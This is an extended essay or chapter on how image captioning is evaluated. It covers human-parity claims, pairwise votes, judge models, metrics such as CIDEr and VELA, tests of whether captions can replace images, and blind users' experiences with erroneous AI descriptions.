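A year before THumB, Microsoft announced that its researchers had reached human parity in captioning. The company said its new system's captions on a benchmark were "more descriptive and accurate" than those people had written for the same images.

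The claim in Microsoft Research's *Novel object captioning surpasses human performance on benchmarks* (2020) is based on CIDEr scores on the nocaps benchmark. Hu, Yin and colleagues describe the system in *VIVO* (2020). They trained it first on images with word tags, such as "accordion", and then on captioned MSCOCO images. It could then name objects that its training captions never mentioned, which is the skill nocaps tests.

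The human baseline that Agrawal and colleagues had set aside scored 85.3 on CIDEr for the nocaps test images, while the best system in their study reached 73.1. They believed nocaps was then the only captioning benchmark on which people still beat the best systems on automatic scores, but VIVO overtook the human baseline within two years.

Microsoft's system, VIVO, wrote captions that resembled the reference captions more closely than another person's caption did. That was real progress in naming unfamiliar objects, but the CIDEr result doesn't establish whether VIVO's captions were more or less accurate than people's. Hu, Yin and colleagues had also finished the training with a reinforcement learning method that captioning researchers use to raise metric scores directly.

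### Pairwise votes

In a pairwise vote, people look at an image with two captions and choose the better one. They don't need to agree on what a score of 4 means, and they can notice differences too small to change a rating on a five-point scale.

CapArena is the largest such study of detailed captions described here. Cheng and colleagues took photographs from DOCCI and included the human descriptions in the comparison alongside those from 14 models, among them GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The annotators were graduate students in language processing, including four of the paper's authors. They chose between two descriptions without knowing the source of either, and could declare a tie.

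Their guidelines told them to look for precision and coverage of the important content, and to penalise invented objects heavily. If two descriptions were about equally good but one was noticeably too long, they were to prefer the other. The guidelines also suggested imagining that a visually impaired person had asked for a description, and considering what picture the text would bring to mind.

Between October 2024 and February 2025, the annotators cast 6,522 votes. They took 142 seconds per vote on average, or about 257 hours in all. In a check on 400 pairs, different annotators agreed 78% of the time. Cheng and colleagues put most of the remaining disagreement down to different views of which parts of an image matter. (The 68% agreement mentioned earlier comes from a check that counts ties as separate verdicts.)

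A little over two minutes per comparison is careful by the standards of such studies, but it isn't long enough to check everything. A human description and one by GPT-4o total about 250 words, which take roughly a minute to read. That leaves about 80 seconds to compare perhaps a hundred details with the image. The annotators must have relied on what stood out, so a vote for a description doesn't mean it is free of errors.

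### From votes to a ranking

Not every pair of captioners meets equally often, and beating a strong opponent should count for more than beating a weak one. CapArena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each captioner $i$ a score $s_i$ and assumes that

$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}}$$

Suppose captioner A wins 75 of 100 votes against B, and B wins 60 of 100 against C. Odds of 3 to 1 put A's score above B's by $\ln 3$, or 1.10. Odds of 3 to 2 put B's score above C's by $\ln 1.5$, or 0.41. A's score is then 1.50 above C's (adding before rounding), and the formula predicts that A would win 82% of votes against C, even if voters never compared the two directly. If they did and A won only 70%, no set of scores would fit all the results exactly. The program would then choose the scores that make all the votes together most probable.

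The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score changes none of them. This means the votes can't determine how good the captioners are in absolute terms. If every captioner made twice as many mistakes but still won and lost the same comparisons, the ranking would be the same.

In *MONET* (2026), annotators compared captions for 5,000 images and could answer "neither" if both captions were inaccurate. The scoring then discarded the "neither" votes. They were the only votes that recorded an absolute failure, which a ranking can't represent.

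### Where GPT-4o matched people

In CapArena's ranking, the best models, such as GPT-4o, matched or passed the human descriptions. Cheng and colleagues call this the first time that models have done so in detailed captioning. Most open models were well behind, except InternVL2-26B, whose strength the researchers attribute to its unusually large image encoder.

Part of the reason is that DOCCI's human writers overlooked details. For a photograph of a yacht, GPT-4o mentioned posters in the windows of a building, which the human writer left out. For a picture of a puppy, the human description has a red leash "leading to the bottom of the image", while GPT-4o wrote that the leash was attached to the puppy's collar and trailed across the grass. A voter who wants to picture the scene has good reason to prefer GPT-4o's descriptions, even though the human ones are not wrong on these points.

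Still, Cheng and colleagues found several kinds of failure that kept coming up:

- **Unusual scenes.** A car was partly stuck under a pickup truck on a tow truck. GPT-4o wrote that the car's front end was off the ground, but it was the rear.
- **Subtle details that matter.** Claude 3.5 Sonnet described one grey cat raising a paw. The paw belonged to a second cat, which the description didn't mention.
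- **Scenes that require an association.** GPT-4o mini described a row of tomato slices as painted shields.
- **Clocks.** Gemini 1.5 Pro read a clock as 1:53 when the time was about 1:07, which puts the minute hand on the wrong side of the twelve.

The first two fit the account of language priors, since each description gives the more usual version of the scene. But models don't always err towards the ordinary. In another photograph, a large dog on someone's lap hides the person's upper body. GPT-4o described a person with the head of a dog, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet described the scene correctly.

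All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones have probably stopped making some of these mistakes. Cheng and colleagues point out that the photographs in the vote mostly show everyday life, and that they did not test artworks or medical images.

### How judge models work

Each human vote in CapArena took more than two minutes, so repeating the study for every new model is impractical. Many researchers now use a judge model instead. They give a multimodal model the image, one or two captions, and instructions much like those for human annotators. The model outputs a verdict, and a program records it.

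Researchers can prompt a model for judgements in different forms, as they can with people. *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?* (2025) uses one prompt to get a choice between two texts and another to get a score between 0 and 1. Researchers can also add a human reference description for the model to use when it is uncertain about the image.

*Understanding AI Evaluation Patterns* (2025) reports that GPT-4V and Gemini models have proved reliable judges of multimodal tasks, with a consistency that rivals human annotators. For detailed captions, this is almost true. Cheng and colleagues tested judge models on the same votes, and the same 91 pairs of models, as the metrics:

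| Source of verdicts | Human verdicts matched (%) | Tau for the ranking | Model pairs in the wrong order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIPScore | 32.5 | −0.45 | 66 |
| LongCLIPScore | 40.0 | −0.12 | 51 |
| CIDEr | 38.4 | −0.21 | 55 |
| METEOR | 57.6 | 0.58 | 19 |
| LLaVA-OneVision as judge | 60.6 | 0.78 | 10 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 62.8 | 0.80 | 9 |
| GPT-4o as judge, with human description | 62.7 | 0.85 | 7 |
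| A second human annotator | 68.3 | – | – |

CLIPScore put more than half of the pairs in the wrong order, so reversing its ranking would have improved it. Its limit on text length can't be the only reason, because LongCLIPScore accepts longer texts and also got more than half of the pairs wrong. METEOR was tolerable on single captions, but its bias towards some systems distorted its ranking.

GPT-4o's judgements came closest to people's. Giving it a human description as a reference did not change its accuracy on single pairs and put only two more pairs of models in the right order, so there is little reason to add references. GPT-4o matched 74% of human verdicts when the two captioners were far apart in the ranking, but only 56% when they were close together and the choice was harder. A second annotator matched 81% and 62%.

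Cheng and colleagues turned this judge into an automatic benchmark, CapArena-Auto. GPT-4o compares a new model's descriptions of 600 images with those of three fixed opponents, one strong and two weaker, and the new model gains a point for each win and loses one for each defeat. A test costs about $4. The same 1,800 comparisons would take human annotators about 71 hours.

The benchmark's results have a 94.3% correlation with the human ranking. This is a rank correlation, so it doesn't mean the judge agrees with people 94.3% of the time. Kendall's tau is 0.82, which amounts to eight pairs of models in the wrong order. The models ranged from LLaVA-1.5, which is old and weak, to GPT-4o, and such a wide range makes a high correlation easier to get. The judge was least accurate when comparing models of similar quality, which is the comparison a developer needs when choosing between two of today's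 leading captioners.

### What judge models get wrong

A common worry is that model judges favour longer descriptions, because a judge that always chose the longer one would look fairly competent in CapArena. GPT-4o's judgements seem to depend on more than length. Gemini 2.0 Flash's descriptions averaged 417 words, but it scored lower on CapArena-Auto than Qwen2.5-VL-72B, whose descriptions averaged 164. Length can sway people too, so Cheng and colleagues warned their annotators about it.

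A model used as a judge may also favour captions in its own style. In CapArena-Auto, GPT-4o is the judge, one of the fixed opponents, and one of the models in the ranking used to validate the benchmark. If it favours details and phrasing like its own, models that write like GPT-4o will gain an advantage. Its average bias in CapArena was only about half of METEOR's, but that is enough to swap two closely ranked models. The average doesn't show how much of the bias came from favouring its own style.

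The most serious weakness of a model judge is that it can't detect some errors. Matsuda and colleagues give an example in which a caption invents a bench and two parked cars. On a scale from 0 to 1, human raters gave it 0.47 for relevance, while GPT-4o gave it 0.9. In HalDec-Bench, models were much worse at recognising errors by strong captioners than by weak ones. An unchanged judge can therefore become less reliable as captioners improve.

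A human reference might help with such errors if its writer noticed the detail in question, but the evidence is mixed. When Matsuda and colleagues gave GPT-4o human references, its agreement with people's relevance ratings fell from 0.37 to 0.26 on one test set and from 0.37 to 0.30 on the other. References seem more useful for choosing between two descriptions than for grading one, though the two studies also differ in other ways.

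### VELA

Developers can also train a smaller model to predict human ratings instead of instructing a general one. In VELA, a metric that Matsuda and colleagues built, a small language model processes the caption together with the human references, and a version of CLIP for long texts compares the caption with the image. A final layer combines the results into scores for descriptiveness, relevance and fluency. Because the language model doesn't generate a written verdict, VELA takes about a quarter of a second per caption, compared with about two seconds for GPT-4o.

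The table compares each judge's ratings with the collected human ones, using a variant of Kendall's tau. The "person" is the average of three people per test set:

| | VELA | GPT-4o without references | A person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Descriptiveness, test A | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Descriptiveness, test B | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Relevance, test A | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Relevance, test B | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
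| Fluency, test A | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Fluency, test B | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

VELA matched or beat individual people on descriptiveness but not on relevance, the rating that depends on errors. In the paper's table, the relevance gap is large on test A and negligible on test B. The gap is uncertain, though, because the paper's text gives different figures for people. With those figures, people lead by only 0.01 on test A, and VELA is slightly ahead on test B.

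Matsuda and colleagues call VELA's overall performance superhuman, meaning that it predicts the collected ratings better than a single person does. This is a narrow achievement. VELA learned from thousands of ratings in the same collection, so it could learn how those annotators used the scale. The six people in the comparison had less opportunity to do so, which probably explains much of VELA's large lead on fluency.

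The design also limits what VELA can detect. Removing the part that uses the image lowered agreement on relevance by only 0.04 on test A and 0.03 on test B, while removing the part that uses the references lowered it by 0.28 and 0.24. VELA therefore scores how well a caption fits an image mostly by comparing the caption with what people wrote about that image. Matsuda and colleagues acknowledge that VELA tends to miss important objects that are small in the picture.

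### Why two surveys sound more optimistic

Two surveys from 2025 are more favourable to newer metrics than CapArena is. Sarto and colleagues found that no metric was best on every set of human ratings, but they concluded that trained metrics remain reliable for long descriptions. LLaVA-1.5's CIDEr score fell from 69.6 to 0.3 when the model switched from short captions to descriptions of about 50 words. A CLIP-based metric fell only from 0.710 to 0.697 when another model's captions grew from 14 words to 124.

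That shows stability but not accuracy, since a metric that gave every caption 0.7 would also be perfectly stable. Sarto and colleagues didn't compare the scores for long descriptions with human judgements. CapArena did, and there the trained metrics Polos and FLEUR were worse than METEOR at ranking the models.

Berger and colleagues compared metrics with human judgements on short captions. When a person had corrected a caption, CLIPScore scored the corrected version higher 80.8% of the time, far more often than any word-overlap metric did. A weighted combination of nine metrics reached 81.4%, and it also agreed with human ratings better than any single metric on all five collections they tested. A metric's agreement with people carries over only to captions like those in the test, so CLIPScore can work well for choosing between two versions of a short caption but be useless for ranking systems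 that write paragraphs.

### What "human-level" has to specify

GPT-4o does about as well as people in CapArena, where voters choose which of two descriptions they prefer, but it scores 12.59% in PerceptionRubrics, where a caption gets zero if it fails any essential check. Both results can be true because a description with a serious error can still win a vote if the other one is worse. If two captioners each failed an essential check on seven images out of ten, they could split the votes evenly, but neither could score above 30% in PerceptionRubrics.

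The images also differ, since CapArena has no dense charts or screenshots. PerceptionRubrics has no human baseline, so GPT-4o's 12.59% doesn't establish that it is below human level on those images. Nor do its votes in CapArena establish that its descriptions are free of errors.

Claims about human-level captioning have rested on very different comparisons:

| Comparison | Human captions | What decided | Result |
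| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VIVO on nocaps, 2020 | One sentence by a crowd worker with a list of the objects | CIDEr | System ahead |
| THumB on MSCOCO, 2021 | One sentence by a crowd worker | Four researchers with a rubric | People ahead |
| CapArena on DOCCI, 2025 | A paragraph that annotators built up in three stages | Votes by graduate students | GPT-4o level or ahead |
| PerceptionRubrics, 2026 | None | A judge model with a list of facts | No comparison |

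Anyone making a claim of this kind first has to specify which people they mean. An expert who describes artworks for a museum is much harder to match than a crowd worker who calls a red panda a brown rodent. The people also need a task that matches the test. The DOCCI writers didn't know that people would vote between their text and a model's, and they might have mentioned the posters if someone had asked them to include everything in the background.

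Time also matters. A person with a minute will leave out most of a crowded image, but with an hour they can zoom in, count and reread. Model developers can also use more computation on a description, so a fair comparison would state the effort on both sides. It would also state how long the judges had, since they can't penalize errors they don't have time to find.

Finally, the claim needs a definition of failure. A captioner can match people on the average share of true claims while making more serious errors. The all-correct rate may favor a person who writes three safe sentences over a model that writes twenty ambitious ones. Reporting precision, recall and the all-correct rate for both people and models would avoid relying on a single standard.

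CapArena's result is roughly that, for everyday photographs, sighted graduate students who spent about two minutes on each pair liked GPT-4o's descriptions at least as much as those in DOCCI. This wording is more specific than "GPT-4o has reached human level", so other researchers could test it, and readers are less likely to assume it applies to charts.

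## Whether a caption can replace the image

The voters in CapArena could see the image, so they could prefer a description without having to rely on it. Someone who uses a caption in place of an image has only the text. To test captions under that condition, researchers give a receiver the caption without the image and measure how well the receiver can still do a task. The result can depend heavily on whether the receiver is a person or a model.

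### Picking one frame out of ten

*Communication breakdown* (Dessì, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2022) uses a task that is hard even with a good caption. The receiver gets a caption and ten frames from the same video scene, and has to pick the frame the caption describes. Random guesses would be right 10% of the time. The first receiver was a CLIP-based retrieval model, which picks the frame closest to the caption in CLIP's shared space.

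The human captions came from people who saw all ten frames and tried to describe what set the target apart, such as a barely visible blue backpack. The machine captions came from ClipCap, which received only the target frame and so had no information about which details would distinguish it. Even so, over 1,872 targets, the retrieval model found the right frame 27.9% of the time with machine captions and 17.4% of the time with human ones. A retrieval model that other researchers had adapted to this task reached 22.3% with the human captions.

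Dessì and colleagues then gave the task to 36 people, using 1,044 of the targets. The retrieval model had found half of these from the machine caption and missed the other half, which fixes its own score with machine captions at 50%:

| Receiver | Right with human captions (%) | Right with machine captions (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 54.3 | 12.8 |
| Retrieval model | 16.3 | 50.0 |

People did well with human captions but scored barely above chance with machine captions. The choice of targets should have helped them, since the model had already found the right frame from half of the machine captions.

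Reading the machine captions doesn't reveal what information the model used. One describes "a person holding a water bottle with a dog in it". To check whether the captions were only good enough to rule out frames from a different part of the scene, the researchers repeated the test with just the target and two neighbouring frames. The model was still right 48.7% of the time, against 33.3% for guessing. The researchers don't know how it does this. ClipCap and the retrieval model both process images with a CLIP encoder, so odd wording in a caption may reflect something about the frame that both systems detect and people don't.

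When one machine writes the captions and another reads them, a good score therefore shows that the captions conveyed some information, but not that a person could have used it. Such a test can also underrate human captions. Training a captioner to raise this kind of score might make its captions more useful to the retrieval model and less useful to people, much as training for CIDEr made some captioners mention more objects that weren't in the image. The evidence comes from one captioner and one retrieval model, both now old, so the size of the effect in current systems is unknown.

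### Answering questions from the caption

A language model that can't process images has no image encoder to share with the captioner. In *CaptionQA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) use such a model, Qwen2.5-72B, to answer multiple-choice questions about images after reading only their captions. Their benchmark has 33,027 questions on 657 images, about 50 per image. The images are everyday photographs, documents, product pages and scenes from the kind of data used to train robots.

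For each group, GPT-5 drafted a list of the kinds of information someone might need, such as colours, positions or the structure of a table, and experts revised it. Three OpenAI models then wrote questions for each item on the list. To remove questions that a model could guess from the wording, the researchers had Qwen2.5-72B answer every question ten times without the image or caption, and dropped the ones it got right more often than expected by chance.

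The reader can also choose "cannot answer from the caption", except on yes-or-no questions. If a question has $K$ ordinary options, its score is

$$s=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the answer is right}\\[2pt] \frac1K+0.05 & \text{if the reader chooses "cannot answer"}\\[2pt] 0 & \text{if the answer is wrong}\end{cases}$$

With four options, "cannot answer" earns 0.30 points, slightly more than the 0.25 that guessing would earn on average. A caption that leaves out a detail therefore loses 0.70 points on the question about it, while one that leads the reader to a wrong answer loses the full point. Even a useless caption can score above zero. One-line captions of about 21 words scored between 47% and 61%, and part of that is probably credit for questions the reader declined to answer.

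When asked to describe the images in detail, GPT-5 scored 90.3%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 79.0% and LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a small open model, scored 66.0%. To find out how much the captions had lost, Yang and colleagues also had the captioning models answer the same questions directly from the images. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy disappeared when the reader had only the caption:

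| Captioner | Everyday photographs | Documents | Product pages | Robot scenes | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 11.3 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 13.8 | 9.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.0 | 10.1 | 5.0 | 15.8 | 10.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 4.9 | 17.0 | 11.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.4 | 8.5 | 8.8 | 29.1 | 16.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 34.1 | 28.7 | 25.0 | 41.8 | 32.4 |

Models that answer questions about images almost equally well can write captions of very different quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and LLaVA-OneVision-7B scored only 1.1 points apart when they answered from the images, but 17.2 points apart when a reader answered from their captions instead. For GPT-5 and LLaVA-OneVision-7B, the gap grew from about 9 points to 32.3. A model can evidently answer a question about a detail correctly, yet omit that detail or get it wrong in an open description.

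The captions probably account for only part of the losses. Qwen2.5-72B answers from the caption, while the captioning model answers from the image, so some of the difference may come from Qwen2.5-72B's mistakes. GPT-5's accuracy of nearly 98% with the images is also partly a result of how the questions were made. GPT-5 helped write them, and a question skipped human review only if GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both gave the expected answer. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may lose less.

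Lengthening captions from 21 words to an average of 317 raised scores by about 34 points, but another 150 words added less than half a point. Telling the models which kinds of information to cover lowered scores in 23 of the 25 categories, compared with a plain request for a long caption. GPT-5's score on documents fell from 90.0% to 72.4%. The models tended to write a short entry for each kind of information and leave out much of what a free description would have contained.

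### Drawing the picture again

*A Reconstruction-Based Framework for Caption Evaluation Beyond Reference Captions* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a caption contains enough information to rebuild the image. An image generator, Qwen-Image, draws a new picture from the caption alone. A multimodal model then takes standard tests of image understanding with the new picture in place of the original. The researchers don't compare the two pictures directly, because a generator could follow the frisbee caption and still put the dog on the other side of the woman.

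They used ten sets of test questions and 13 captioners. The table compares the original images with the best captioner for each kind of test:

| Kind of test | Score with original images | Best score with rebuilt images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions about the scene | 65.8 | 61.0 |
| Maths and diagrams | 33.4 | 30.1 |
| Reading text in the image | 61.4 | 41.5 |
| Locating objects | 36.5 | 23.7 |
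| Average over all ten sets | 52.3 | 43.7 |

The rebuilt pictures worked almost as well as the originals for general questions about the scene, but much worse for reading text and locating objects. Captions often omit small print and exact positions. But the image generator can also garble text or mirror a layout that the caption described correctly, so a low score could come from either the caption or the generator.

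Models can answer many questions of this kind with no image at all, as the *MIRAGE* experiments found, so the ratio of 43.7 to 52.3, or 84%, doesn't measure how much of what matters in an image the best captions preserve. Tang and colleagues report no score for a blank picture, but even Google's Show and Tell design from 2015, which writes one short sentence, averaged 20.8.

The generator can also hide omissions. If a caption says "a kitchen" without mentioning the sink, the generator will probably draw one anyway. Leaving out something typical may therefore lower a caption's score less than leaving out something unusual. That might be fair to a reader with ordinary expectations, but it makes the score depend on what the generator tends to add. Because the generator and the judge both belong to the Qwen family, related captioners could also have an advantage. Qwen3-VL-32B came first overall,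 but only a quarter of a point ahead of second-placed InternVL3.5-38B.

Nobody has yet compared this score with human judgements of the same captions. Tang and colleagues call that comparison the main check that remains, and they present the method as a supplement to human evaluation.

### Captions written before anyone asks

AI agents that work on long tasks have to keep a record of earlier screens and scenes, and could store captions instead of images. Kim, Min and Jung (2026) tested this in *Read Before You Use* with an agent memory system called AUGUSTUS. They selected 245 questions for which the record contained everything needed to answer when accurate reference captions replaced the images. They then replaced the images with captions from two small models, which wrote three to six sentences per image without access to the questions. They used GPT-6-Luna to judge whether the record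 still contained everything needed to answer.

A caption could replace the image in 60.8% of cases when GPT-4o-mini wrote it and in 67.3% when Qwen3-VL-4B did. In most of the other cases, the caption still included some of the necessary facts. Larger captioning models might preserve more, and the percentages depend on the judge's verdicts.

The missing details were often minor parts of the scene. One question was what appeared next to the mouse cursor on a Windows desktop. The answer was a small loading spinner, which GPT-4o-mini left out and Qwen3-VL-4B called a gear icon. Another was what showed that a plan on a whiteboard was still under revision. Qwen3-VL-4B mentioned the dates in the corner, but not that someone had crossed them out. A person describing the same whiteboard in a few sentences might well have left that out too.

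Kim and colleagues also had Qwen3-VL-4B answer the questions from each kind of record:

| Record | Questions answered correctly (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Original images | 53.9 |
| Captions by Qwen3-VL-4B | 48.6 |
| Captions by GPT-4o-mini | 46.9 |
| Original images plus captions by Qwen3-VL-4B | 52.1 |
| Reference captions | 75.6 |

Replacing the images with reference captions raised accuracy by more than 20 points. The comparison favours those captions, because the researchers kept only questions that the reference captions could answer. Still, it shows that a receiver that is bad at reading images can do better with a good caption than with the image itself, so accuracy with the image isn't always an upper limit.

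### Who chooses the questions

All these tests are limited because whoever chooses the questions decides what counts as a good caption. A caption that covers everything in the CaptionQA lists can still miss the joke in a cartoon, and a false claim does not lower the score if no question addresses it. Yang and colleagues accept this. They think usefulness depends on the field, and that researchers who care about a different use should write a different list. Using fifty questions per image also makes it less likely that one odd question determines the result.

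However, the score weights all questions equally, so the colour of a cushion counts as much as the total on an invoice. A captioner could lose 9 points on details nobody would miss or on the few that matter most. A gated score, by contrast, puts essential facts first.

The best balance between detail and accuracy can depend on what a caption is used for, even when only models use it. In *CAPEval*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) had ten captioners describe the same training images, then trained other models on each set of captions. They measured precision and coverage, which here means the share of listed facts that a caption mentions, rightly or wrongly. For models that answer questions about images, coverage predicted performance after training and precision had no clear effect. The reverse was true for models that generate images.

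Ten captioners is a small sample for separating two influences, and for the question-answering models the link with coverage was barely statistically significant. Still, the result is a reason not to choose a captioner by a single quality score. For example, InternVL3.5-1B produced slightly better captions for training question-answering models than the larger InternVL3.5-8B, and also had slightly higher coverage.

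### Blind readers and wrong captions

Unlike the models in these tests, people who can't see an image may have to decide whether to retweet a photograph or take a medicine. Their main difficulty is that a false caption may look just like a true one. For *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*, MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues (2017) first watched six blind Twitter users go through 14 tweets with images captioned by Microsoft software. Six captions were mostly accurate, four were correct but incomplete and four were completely wrong. The researchers warned the participants that some captions would be wrong, and many captions came with a statement of how confident the software was.

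The participants still believed many of the wrong captions. If a caption didn't fit the tweet, they tended to invent a story that connected the two. One tweet from Hillary Clinton said some people think the country's best days are over and urged readers to prove them wrong. The photograph showed her walking onto a stage, but the caption, which began with a low-confidence warning, described a man doing a skateboard trick at night. One woman decided the skateboarder must be an older man, which would explain the text. She had said she trusted the captions only half the time and usually checked photographs with her daughter before sharing them, but she said she would probably have retweeted this tweet.

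In another tweet, the *New York Times* asked, "Why isn't Italy kinder to gays?" The image showed two copies of Michelangelo's David, but the caption described a person with a tennis racquet, and one participant guessed that she was a gay tennis player. Another participant said, "I have to trust them because I don't have any form of reference."

MacLeod and colleagues then ran an online experiment with 100 blind and visually impaired people. Each person went through ten tweets with captions in one of four wordings. For half of the participants, the wording stressed the chance that the caption was right ("There's an 80% chance that's a cat"), and for the other half, the chance that it was wrong ("There's a 20% chance I'm wrong"). Within each half, some people got percentages and others got words such as "really confident".

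Overall trust in the captions averaged 3.9 out of 5, with no clear difference between wordings. However, hearing about the chance of error made people slightly more sceptical of captions that didn't fit the tweet. They gave these captions an average trust rating of 1.8 on a three-point scale, compared with 2.0 from other participants, and rated them less helpful for understanding the image (3.4 against 3.8 out of 5). They rated captions that did fit as slightly more helpful than other participants did (4.0 against 3.8).

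A poor fit with the tweet is also an unreliable sign of error. In one tweet about wildlife photographs, the caption described a bear swimming, which fit the tweet well, but the picture showed two otters. In another, the software gave a 98% probability that an animal on a golf course was a horse, but it was an alligator. Warnings based on the software's confidence can help only if that confidence is roughly accurate.

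Captions at that time were wrong far more often and more wildly than current ones, so these trust ratings may not apply today. But a caption that mentions a skateboarder in a political tweet gives readers a reason to doubt it. Mistakes in current captions are usually plausible details that rarely clash with the surrounding text, so readers have less reason to doubt them.

### What users report now

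Many blind and low-vision people now use AI descriptions routinely. *Innovation for Access* (Hanuschock and Silverman, 2026), written for the American Foundation for the Blind, analysed a 2025 survey of 1,735 people with and without disabilities. Of the blind and low-vision participants, 79% used AI to describe images or read text. Among the 290 such users in the analysis, 51% did so at least once a day. For reading text, 93% used it, and more than three-quarters used it for photographs, for scenes, and for details such as what is in a can.

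*When Help Makes Things Up* (2026), a post on the blog SmarterArticles, summarises Adnin and Das's interviews with 19 blind people. The participants valued descriptions from Be My AI, a feature of the app Be My Eyes, for being more thorough than those sighted helpers usually gave. AI can also replace a human reader for private documents. In the foundation's survey, 60% of all users of visual descriptions, with or without disabilities, would prefer AI to a person for reading sensitive information if the tool didn't save or share the images. Among disabled users, 17% would prefer AI if a technology company received the images.

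Most users rated the descriptions mostly accurate (57%) or extremely accurate (8%). However, 21% of blind and low-vision users said an AI mistake had hurt them, compared with 9% of sighted users. One participant used AI to read tax forms that were incompatible with a screen reader and got information that would have led to serious filing mistakes if a person hadn't checked it.

The 21% is a share of people, not of descriptions. Someone who uses the tool every day gets hundreds of descriptions a year, so they could encounter a harmful mistake even if the error rate is low. The figure may also include near misses such as the tax forms. But it leaves out mistakes that users never discovered.

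Survey results suggest that undiscovered mistakes are common. Disabled users rated image descriptions as more accurate than nondisabled users did, although they are less likely to be able to compare a description with its image. The pattern was reversed for automatic speech captions, which 50% of disabled users and 59% of nondisabled users called mostly accurate. In an earlier report on the same survey, quoted by SmarterArticles, the foundation concludes that disabled people can detect errors in speech captions better than errors in image descriptions. That is plausible, but the groups also use the tools for different things. Blind users mostly use them to read printed text, which may be easier for AI than the pictures that some sighted users ask about.

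Newer tools let people ask follow-up questions, so the first description doesn't have to contain everything. *Say It My Way* describes a study of this kind of use, in which eleven blind people learned five ways to customise answers, such as stating the style they wanted or what they were trying to find out. They then kept a ten-day diary of their everyday use of Be My AI. The study's premise is that assistive tools still give blind users little control, and that control matters more to people who rely on the answers in high-stakes situations.

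Follow-up questions help with omissions, because the user can ask for a missing detail and the model still has the image. They are less likely to help with hallucinations. A user who doesn't suspect a mistake has no reason to ask, and a second answer from the same model may repeat the mistake. In *Misfitting With AI*, a study of how 26 blind people verify AI output, Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024) point out that the features developers had built to explain such output often also depended on vision.

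### What a mistake costs

Every false claim lowers precision by the same amount, but people consider some errors worse than others. Van Miltenburg, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Gradations of Error Severity in Automatic Image Descriptions*, wrote four false descriptions in Chinese for each of seven photographs. Each differed from the correct description by a single character, so a score based on the number of changed characters would rate them all the same. For a man in a yellow shirt playing tennis, the false descriptions changed the man to a woman or a boy, the shirt to a coat, or yellow to purple.

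Sixty-one sighted volunteers saw each false description together with the photograph and the correct description, and rated its quality from 0 to 100:

| Error | Average rating |
| --- | --- |
| Age | 50.6 |
| Type of clothing | 45.9 |
| Gender | 41.0 |
| Colour of clothing | 36.5 |

Age errors were clearly less serious than gender or colour errors, and errors in the type of clothing were less serious than colour errors. The other differences could be due to chance. The researchers had expected colour errors to matter less than clothing-type errors, because a garment's colour is secondary to what the garment is. They suspect that people judged colour errors harshly because these are easy to recognise at a glance. Heracleous (2022), in *Gradations of error severity in Automatic Image Descriptions in English*, repeated the experiment with English speakers and again found that severity depends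 on the type of error.

The colour of clothing was also the most common specific error in the 2017 audit of short captions. So the red shirt in the frisbee caption is a typical mistake, and one that sighted people dislike once someone points it out.

These ratings measure how bad an error looks to someone who has the photograph and the right answer, not how much it harms a reader who has neither. If a caption gets the colour of the shirt wrong, a blind person who wants to know what is happening in the park would barely be affected, but one looking for a friend in a blue shirt could go to the wrong person. Van Miltenburg and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not hold for blind users and that the severity of an error would depend on what the description is for.

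They suggest that a system should weigh how useful a detail is, how likely it is to be wrong and how much a mistake would matter. Suppose a true detail is worth $b$ to the reader, a false one costs $c$, leaving it out costs nothing, and the chance of error is $q$. Including the detail then pays off on average if

$$(1-q)\,b>q\,c,\qquad\text{or}\qquad q<\frac{b}{b+c}$$

If $b$ and $c$ are both 1 for the colour of a shirt (all values here are invented), the captioner should mention the colour if it is more than 50% likely to be right. For the dose on a medicine label, $b$ might be 10 and $c$ 990, so the captioner should state the dose only if it is more than 99% likely to be right. A captioner that applies the same threshold to both will leave out harmless details or include dangerous errors.

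One blind participant in the foundation's survey used AI to read the instructions on a tube of skin medication. The answer was "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day". The participant recognised the mistake immediately, because a tube of cream contains no tablets, and decided to have a person confirm such instructions in future. The participant would have had no such clue if the answer had been to apply the cream four times a day instead of twice.

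## Attempts to close the accuracy gap

Readers who depend on captions can't catch every mistake, so captioning models have to make fewer. The models of 2015 already wrote fluent sentences, but many of those sentences were false, so fluency doesn't guarantee accuracy. It is less clear whether improving accuracy requires specific methods or just larger models and more data.

### Two early predictions

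Vinyals and colleagues expected captioners to improve as collections of captioned images grew. Their system scored 4 BLEU points higher on the Flickr8k test images when trained on Flickr30k than when trained on the much smaller Flickr8k. But training on MSCOCO, which is larger still, lowered the scores by about 10 points, probably because its annotators worked under different instructions.

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), Lake, Ullman and colleagues showed captions by a neural network that named the main objects correctly but missed what was happening. For example, the network described a crashing airliner as a plane parked at an airport. They argued that the network had no model of physical forces, people's mental states or cause and effect, and that machines would have to build such models instead of only recognising patterns.

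Models have since become much better at what those examples were meant to test. In Murlidaran and Eckstein's comparison, the newest models described complicated social scenes in film frames almost as well as the most popular human descriptions did. Most remaining mistakes in long captions concern details like colours, positions and small print. The crash caption is therefore weaker evidence for Lake and colleagues' argument than it was in 2016, though a good description doesn't prove that a model understands causes.

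### Better image information and better examples

A captioner can't describe what its image network discards, so one remedy is to give it more information about the image. Tests by Rohrbach and colleagues support this, since their captioner named far more objects that weren't in the image when it had less information about where things were.

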